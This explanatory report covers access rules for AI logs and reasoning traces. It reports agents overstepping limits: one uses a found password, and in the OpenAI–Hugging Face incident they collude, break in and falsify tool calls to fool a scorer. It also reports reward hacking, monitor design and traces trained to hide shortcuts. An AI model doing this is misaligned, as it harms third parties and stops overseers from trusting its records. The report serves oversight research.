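# Access rules for AI interaction logs and reasoning traces

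## What the records contain and who asks to see them

AI companies store records of how people and programs use their models. An interaction log records the prompt, the model's output, the time and the account for one exchange. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps with other software, the company can also store an agent transcript, the full record of the run. Access rules determine who may see these records, in what form and under what conditions. People who read them can sometimes catch a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users, which is known as misalignment. The records also contain private messages, company secrets and, occasionally, the steps of a cyberattack.

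### One agent run, layer by layer

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a roofing company asks an agent why the company paid a supplier twice in March, and mentions that Tom, who normally approves payments, is at home after surgery. That message is the prompt, and it already contains health information about a man who may never have used the service.

The agent writes at the start of its reasoning trace that it needs the March payments. It queries the payments database, which is a tool call (a command to other software), and the database returns two payments of $4,180. The approval history would explain them, but opening it requires an administrator's login. The agent lists the files on the shared drive and finds one with Tom's password in it. It writes in its trace that the user never gave permission to use the password, but that it can't finish without the history. It then logs in with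 the password. Its final answer explains that someone entered the invoice under two reference numbers and offers a polite draft email to the supplier, but doesn't mention the password.

The records also include account data, which link the run to a person and a company through an email address, a billing record and the times of use. A monitor, a program that scans records for misbehaviour, gives the run a score of 0.83 out of 1 for unauthorised use of a login, which is high enough to queue it for a human reviewer.

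Someone who sees only the prompt and the final answer would think the agent had done the job well. The tool calls show the login. Only the trace suggests that the agent had noticed it lacked permission, and that evidence depends on the trace being truthful. The tool results contain Tom's actual password, which anyone who reads them could use.

Real runs follow the same pattern. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a developer guide from the Chinese AI company, gives a harmless example in which a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou and the model reasons that it needs the date, calls a date tool, reasons again, calls a weather tool and answers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, likewise separates reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer into distinct blocks. This separation is useful for anyone drafting an access rule, because the rule could give an outside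 reader the tool calls, with passwords blanked out, without the account data.

Even a complete transcript can mislead an investigator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an agent causes harm: activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools. In one of its examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it never received all the error messages from the terminal. An investigator with only the transcript could easily blame bad reasoning.

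### Customer use, internal use, tests and training

The roofing run is a record of customer use. The AI company holds it, the roofing company holds parts of it, and contracts and privacy law limit what either may do with it. Some customers arrange zero data retention, which means that, with some exceptions, the AI company does not store their prompts and outputs. The customer may then hold the only record.

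Records of internal use come from the AI company's own staff and systems. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations. Most of these transcripts raise no customer privacy concerns, but they are full of source code and research plans. Outsiders have no copies, so they can't tell whether a set of transcripts is complete.

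Safety tests produce a third body of records. These tend to contain little personal data and, when the test involves hacking, a lot of detail about attack techniques. The best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which suggests that it monitored its customers' agents more closely than its own.

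Unlike the other records, training records pair each transcript with a reward. During training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigators found a run in which an agent was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a vulnerability to get at the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. A reader could tell from the transcript alone that the agent cheated, but would need the reward to see that training may have taught the model to cheat again.

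### Why users often see a summary

A reasoning trace is text that people can read if they have access to it. *What is reasoning*, a blog post, explains that in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the reasoning is the same sort of text as the answer, and software sorts it into a separate stream. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can read that stream, but a company that runs the model on its servers can withhold it.

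When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it chose to hide the model's reasoning traces from users and show them a model-written summary instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains the decision. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user. The model had to write freely for this to work, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow company policy or please users. But traces without that training might contain things the company did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

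Competitors were more open for a while. DeepSeek let all users read the full trace of its R1 model, which became hugely popular, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council. Anthropic returned the full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude 4, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers in *Extended thinking* that they had to contact their account team to get the full text. Google removed raw traces from its API, the interface through which customers' programs call a model, and later from AI Studio, its workbench for developers. Developers protested in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, where a Google representative replied that raw thoughts could become a critical requirement of AI systems as models do more of their work inside the reasoning.

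The large American providers now generally return summaries of reasoning traces, according to documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's *Gemini thinking*, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, which covers the Grok models. DeepSeek still returns the trace itself.

| Provider and model | What an API customer can read | How the full trace leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent Claude models | A summary, on request | Encrypted |
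| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary, on request | Encrypted, when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 | A summary, on request | As an encrypted representation |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | A summary | Encrypted |
| DeepSeek, V4 | The raw trace | As plain text |

The encrypted version lets a model pick up its reasoning where it left off. The customer's program sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it. Customers pay for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) of the hidden trace, so they can work out how long the model reasoned without learning what it wrote. Asking the model directly may not help, because on several Claude models a request to put the internal reasoning into the answer can trigger a refusal.

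At Anthropic, a different model summarises the reasoning trace, and the company says the key ideas survive. In the roofing case, "checked the approval history to find the cause" would be a fair summary, but it would omit the one sentence that a safety reviewer needs. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* said in 2025 that outsiders had no tools for testing summaries against full traces, and outsiders who never get the full trace still can't run that test. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users of one tool can view "the full thinking process", but later describes what the tool displays as a summary. A contract or statute that asks for "the model's reasoning" should therefore specify whether it means the raw trace or a summary.

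### Who asks, and what they want to find out

Company staff are the first to read the records. Security teams look for customers who misuse the model, and researchers look for misbehaviour by the model itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI included more monitoring of reasoning traces in its action plan.

Outside evaluators want to check the company's account of its models. After the incident, METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous behaviour, sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to form an independent view of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation*, by the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), draws on the agents' transcripts and the messages they sent one another. Bengio and colleagues call for independent third parties to have secure access when they assess models that may behave differently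 under test.

Regulators usually want to know whether a company broke the law or kept its promises, and legislators want to know whether the law needs changing. In August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena (a legally binding demand for evidence) about the Hugging Face incident, and Axios reported that other state attorneys general had also made requests. Courts and police more often focus on one person or event. A detective wants to know what a suspect typed, and a judge in a damages case wants to know what the model replied.

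The public, including journalists and rival companies, mostly wants to know what happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack a week after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI was promising a technical report once it finished its review. Customers' requests fall somewhere between those of the public and those of the evaluators. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argued for graded disclosure, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators of high-risk systems. This proposal outlines tiered access but omits the conditions needed to make it work.

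### Four interests in conflict

These requests conflict because the same few lines of a transcript can serve or damage four interests: detecting misalignment, protecting privacy, guarding trade secrets and preventing misuse. In the roofing run, the agent's remark about permission is the evidence of misalignment. Tom's surgery is private, and a reader could misuse his password to break in. If the agent belonged to a company with an unusual method of planning its work, the trace might reveal that method to a competitor. With enough such traces, the competitor could also train a model on them (distillation).

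A reviewer can delete some private details, such as a mention of surgery or a password, without losing any evidence. Redaction is harder when an agent misbehaves by inventing a new attack, because the evidence and the dangerous instructions are the same text.

The need to detect harmful intent can also be a reason not to publish traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, praises traces as a way to catch such intent before a model acts, but does not recommend publishing them. It warns that companies under public scrutiny would train their models to write presentable traces, which nobody could then rely on. The argument also suits companies that would rather not publish for commercial reasons, but that doesn't make it wrong. It is much weaker against an evaluator who reads traces in confidence. A regulator who can fine a company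 for what a trace contains falls somewhere in between, since the threat of a fine could also push the company to train for presentable traces.

### Keeping, reading, copying and publishing

Much of the argument over access fails to distinguish between keeping a record, letting someone read it, handing over a copy and publishing it. An objection to one of these often does not apply to another. The Forum's brief, for instance, opposes only publication.

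Whoever stores a record can't always read it. Under zero data retention at OpenAI, the customer stores the encrypted trace and only OpenAI can decrypt it. SpaceXSI by default sends an encrypted trace with every Grok 4.7 response through its main API, but it can also store the trace on its own servers. Encryption doesn't always prevent users from reading a trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* disclosed that a user could edit the earlier part of a conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print the hidden reasoning. Anthropic now blocks such edits for newer accounts, and for every account on its latest models. On some models it also ties each encrypted trace to the account that produced it, partly because traces can contain private information and customers sometimes share or leak transcripts without realising what the encrypted traces contain.

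The acts also differ in how far a company can undo them. It can delete a record it has kept, and it can withdraw a reader's login, but it can't make the reader forget what they have read. Once it hands over a copy, as it normally does when answering a subpoena for documents, it depends on the recipient's security and good faith, and it can't undo publication at all.

METR's three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and the public later got a written report with some material removed. According to the report's redaction statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. The investigators could give that assurance only because they had read more than they were allowed to publish.

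## What outside investigators were shown after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI published the terms of their access along with their findings. Readers can therefore trace how their access was handled, from the agreement to the last redaction, and see which terms affected what the investigators learned.

### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each task describes a flaw in a program, and the model must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Some of the tasks seem impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

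OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each one to work alone, without internet access. On July 8, some agents that were stuck began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached production servers and copied private data and code. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

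OpenAI had records of the problem long before it understood them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that led back to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

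### The terms of access

On July 29 OpenAI reached an agreement with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They arrived that evening for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and again on August 15. They published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own.

The agreement listed seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part and what OpenAI used them for, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions METR had proposed the day before for such investigations.

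Everything else was out of scope, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts it supplied dated from July 7 or later.

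The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI staff assembled. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access too. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the model with one detail changed, such as giving it a solvable task, to see whether it would still cheat.

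METR took no payment but accepted free API credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth of them to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards at first interfered with analysing transcripts full of hacking, so the company provided access to the model without them. It also raised the limit on how much text the team could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Anyone drafting an access agreement could easily forget such terms, but without them three people could have made almost no use of the transcripts in six days.

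### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and a set of agent transcripts with raw reasoning traces. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The set of transcripts grew a great deal between the first and last visits.

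| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | A new set of 1,196, making about 1,300 with the old one | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find intruders, but it was poorly suited to finding out how many agents stayed out of the attack or what the attackers had been working on before it.

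During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three, and OpenAI found six in a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them to transcripts in the set. Allowing for some misses, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

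On August 3, the investigators had already sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, which they described as optional. OpenAI had turned it down because reconstructing the data would take too long. After the 30% result, OpenAI produced a new set using a much simpler rule. The set included every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13, on either of the two models, that contained the message board's address. An outsider can understand this rule and work out what it would miss.

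The team then repeated its check on the enlarged set, using 100 random messages from the whole board. It found the exact step at which an agent wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more, it was fairly confident that an agent in the set wrote the message, though the step was missing. One message remained unexplained. If the transcripts had included the agents that wrote only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one message from an agent outside the set about 4% of the time, so the investigators' estimate of "well over 95%" is reasonable, if a little generous for a sample of that size. The figure in the table is lower because many transcripts are incomplete. Some break off early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's virtual computer reset.

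The check could not detect agents that read the board without posting, or agents that communicated only by other routes. The investigators found some traffic elsewhere but think it was a small minority.

The additional transcripts corrected mistakes as well as filling gaps. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents, but until the third visit the team thought it was a stage in a large project. When they had only the smaller set of transcripts, they also did not know that agents had falsified parts of the records.

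Even the full set lacked a time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the staff time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

### Why the agents joined the attack

In July, AI executives wanted to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour, Fortune reported. Hugging Face's own records could not have shown this. The reasoning traces did, and the explanation in them differed from the common press account, in which the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test.

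Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would go through their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They put most of their effort into fooling this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags on the first night.

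To see how common this motive was, the investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason in the reasoning trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Logins or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
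| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the counts don't firmly establish which was more common. The traces they quote support the general picture. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

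Like that agent, most knew they were out of bounds. A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

### Falsified tool calls

The agents tried to tamper with their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain tool calls that agents falsified, so that the recorded command or result differs from the real one. In a typical example, a command that should have printed REAL appears with the output SPOOFTEST. All the cases the investigators found were small tests like this and easy to recognise. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript.

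The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI models that searched for falsified calls missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators also concede that they would not detect good enough tampering. They doubt that it happened because they found no half-successful attempts, which they would have expected to see between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

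The agents falsified tool calls but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning traces, where they discussed the tampering quite openly. This matters for access rules because companies are more protective of reasoning traces, and a rule might give outsiders only the tool calls on the assumption that they are the more reliable evidence. In this case, the traces helped expose the falsification. Setting it up also left signs among the tool calls, so a careful reader without the traces might still have caught it, but with much more difficulty.

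OpenAI gives a different account, writing that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts it gave the investigators. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt believed they had the real transcripts that a scoring model would have used. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was outside their scope. Nobody has publicly resolved the disagreement, which is important because OpenAI's main remedy is to have monitors read more of these records.

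### Relying on AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators read selected passages and some random ones themselves and left the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they often ran as a hierarchy of agents. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One of the researchers jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

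Some of the errors were ordinary, such as when an AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to favor the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

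GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they wrote that it could have lied without their noticing. Their claims therefore deserve less trust the more they depend on the model's judgement. Counting the messages on the board or confirming that a quoted passage exists takes little judgement, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans takes a lot, and a model sympathetic to the agents would be likely to miss such attempts.

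Without AI, the investigators would have had to do far less. They considered an inquiry of this kind completely infeasible in the time they had, though they thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI would be very unlikely to send transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, and an access agreement could ask for that.

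### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact anything else that was not already public. It also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. The two sides exchanged drafts from August 1 to August 24.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from raw reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Because of the limit, they left out at least one passage entirely. In it, an agent reasoned about whether its new tampering technique could fool the scorer, and the investigators were too unsure of the passage's meaning to paraphrase it.

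OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, includes what appears to be the original of one of the paraphrases, so readers can compare the two. An agent was considering whether to help another agent with research that would not benefit its own task. It wrote, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In the investigators' version, the help "might free other agents' time", and those agents could then find a generally useful approach. That is a fair guess at the meaning, but the original doesn't specify whose time. The wording also can't have been very secret, since OpenAI published it. A limit on the number of excerpts applies regardless of whether an excerpt would reveal anything to a competitor.

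OpenAI also redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering an estimate. They first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time on the board to resets, but considered this too high as a measure of lost activity and put the loss at 3 to 4%. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. According to the report's redaction statement, nothing else important is missing, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the lower estimate.

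The investigators did much of their writing after leaving the building, when they no longer had access to the transcripts. In footnotes, they admit that they lost track of which agent had produced one excerpt, had to guess how two halves of a message fit together, and never confirmed whether one agent carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to. A few hours of access to check the final draft would have let them resolve most of these questions.

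### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, but covers a longer period. It begins with the first stray files that agents wrote in April and ends after July 19, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It also covers training, which the investigators could not examine. OpenAI used AI to review reasoning traces and actions from millions of runs, and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those training runs, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

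Readers cannot check these findings because OpenAI published graphs of the trends but not the transcripts behind them. They also cannot check OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that claim after tuning its monitors on the incident itself. An outside team could have tested it on the preserved transcripts if the investigation had covered safeguards.

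The two reports don't always agree. The investigators wrote that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counted fourteen. More importantly, OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to find the solutions to their tasks online, whereas the investigators think that most were trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's summary post is closer to the investigators' view. It acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

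OpenAI's technical report quotes very little of the evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omits both the prompt given to the agents and the messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The report's example of a message between agents is hypothetical. The summary post includes about a dozen excerpts from reasoning traces, all chosen by OpenAI. According to the investigators' description, which is the best public source for the prompt, the agents were to use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used anything else.

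### The dispute over scope and independence

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, many commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* praised the investigators but complained about their terms. One commenter called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody from outside was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The commenter also objected that the investigators had used a model involved in the incident to analyse it, arguing that this method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together.

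The complaint about scope is well founded, for a reason the commenters did not mention. The July 13 cut-off also limited how far the investigators could verify evidence from the period they did cover. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had administrator access to the systems that hosted it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not check, because they had no transcripts from after July 13.

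Another commenter went too far in arguing that a report OpenAI could redact was not independent in any sense, and that OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. OpenAI did not stop the investigators from publishing the finding about falsified tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report, or a long account of what they could not check. The right to describe these limits also seems to have given them some leverage. Each time a draft stated that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and let them work with more data. A company has good reason to supply missing transcripts if the public report would otherwise state that outsiders saw less than a third of the activity.

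The investigators defend the exercise as an excellent precedent and credit OpenAI with bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. They also say they felt pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage the next company from letting anyone in. In a footnote they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They don't identify those judgement calls, so readers can't tell what a team without such worries would have written. The commenter who disputed their independence wanted AI companies to grant as much access as the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and to give up control over the text. Failing that, the commenter suggested that legislators consider making such investigations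 compulsory for serious incidents.

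## How much the records reveal about misalignment

Before legislators make outside investigations compulsory, they need to know how much investigators are likely to find. The main argument for access is that outsiders would expose misalignment that a company had missed or kept quiet about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a recent case that supports this argument. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to third parties' systems. In August, preparing transcripts to share with METR led staff to a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

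Usually, though, someone has to recognise misbehaviour by reading a transcript. How often they succeed depends on whether they can see the reasoning trace and whether it accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

### How a monitor reads a transcript

No company has enough staff to read all its records, so another language model usually reads them first. This monitor receives a description of the agent's task, a list of things to look for and the transcript, and it outputs a score, like the 0.83 in the roofing case. The company can set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on transcripts it believes to be free of misbehaviour and choosing a score that only a few of them, say 5%, exceed. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but gives staff more false alarms to read.

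After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Small error rates matter at this scale, because if Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have had about 9,000 false alarms. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It could reveal little about misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access, because Claude never saw those transcripts.

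### What the trace adds

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that they had used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to watch a much stronger reasoning model during training. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend. It detected reward hacking much better when it could read the model's reasoning traces than when it saw only actions and outputs.

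In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later built a broad set of tests around the same comparison. They give their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, the trace alone, the actions alone (tool calls, their results and the final answer) or everything. The hard part is establishing what the agent really did, which they need to know to mark the monitor's answers.

One solution is to set an impossible task. If an agent is told to write a program shorter than any working program could be, and its code passes the checks, it must have cheated. Another is to use mathematics and physics problems that have hard-to-guess answers and only a few known routes to them. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly took one of those routes, so the testers can check whether the monitor finds it in the record.

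Other tests change one thing in the prompt and look for a change in behaviour. In an example from Guan and colleagues, testers add to a four-option question that a Stanford professor favours D. Without the hint, an agent that guesses picks D 25% of the time. If it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, it picks D 85% of the time. The monitor has to work out when the hint was responsible. The testers can't know this for any single run, but they can calculate that the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for detection. The true share in the example is 94%, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The results therefore slightly overstate how well monitors detect influence. Guan and colleagues recommend designing tests so that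 agents rarely choose the hinted answer by chance, which reduces this problem.

The basic score multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor catches by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Monitors that saw only actions had middling scores. Those that saw only traces, without tool calls or answers, did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those that saw everything generally did best. Outsiders would therefore lose much of their ability to detect misalignment if an access rule gave them the tool calls but withheld the traces as trade secrets. The loss would be smaller where the command itself is the offence, like the login in the roofing case. Many of the OpenAI tests depend on why an agent did something, which often can't be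 determined from a list of commands.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, so a model that a customer has set to low effort tends to leave poorer evidence. Requirements for interaction logs should therefore include the effort setting. Monitors also did better when testers asked the agent follow-up questions and let the monitors read the agent's reasoning about those questions. Asking follow-up questions requires access to the model as well as its records.

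The monitors missed some real misbehaviour in tests where the agent's tools failed or it lacked information it needed. Some agents falsely told the user that they had finished the work. This kind of lie takes no planning, so the agent has little reason to write anything incriminating first.

The OpenAI results may be too optimistic for today's models. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5, o3 and other models that companies have since replaced, and newer designs may do more of their reasoning out of sight. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines small models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing each word. Monitors given only the actions again did much worse than monitors given the traces. In some selected examples, extra loops shortened the final answer so that it no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had influenced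 it, though the trace still did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which also lets a model work outside its written reasoning. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

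### From planted hints to trained silence

Early studies of traces tested whether they were faithful, meaning whether they reflected the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers planted hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Anthropic's alignment researchers still cite this work as a reason for caution. But a model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, and it is much less clear that it could plan a long cyberattack that way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) pointed out that existing tests did not separate a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so.

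Later work concentrates on cases where the model needs to reason. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from the principle that if a misdeed requires reasoning, the trace must contain the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. It proposes using difficult tasks that the model can solve to measure whether a person can follow the trace and whether the trace covers the steps needed for the answer. Guan and colleagues go further and argue that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as a monitor can predict from the record what the agent is doing. This standard is sensible for catching misbehaviour as it happens, but less helpful to an investigator or a court that needs to know why an agent acted.

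Training can also make a trace less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the trace, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty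 very likely caused the drop in discussion.

A reader who tracked only how often the model wrote about cheating would have concluded that training was going well, when cheating was becoming more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone reading transcripts one at a time would have done better, because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google gave this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

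### Replaying the AISI incident

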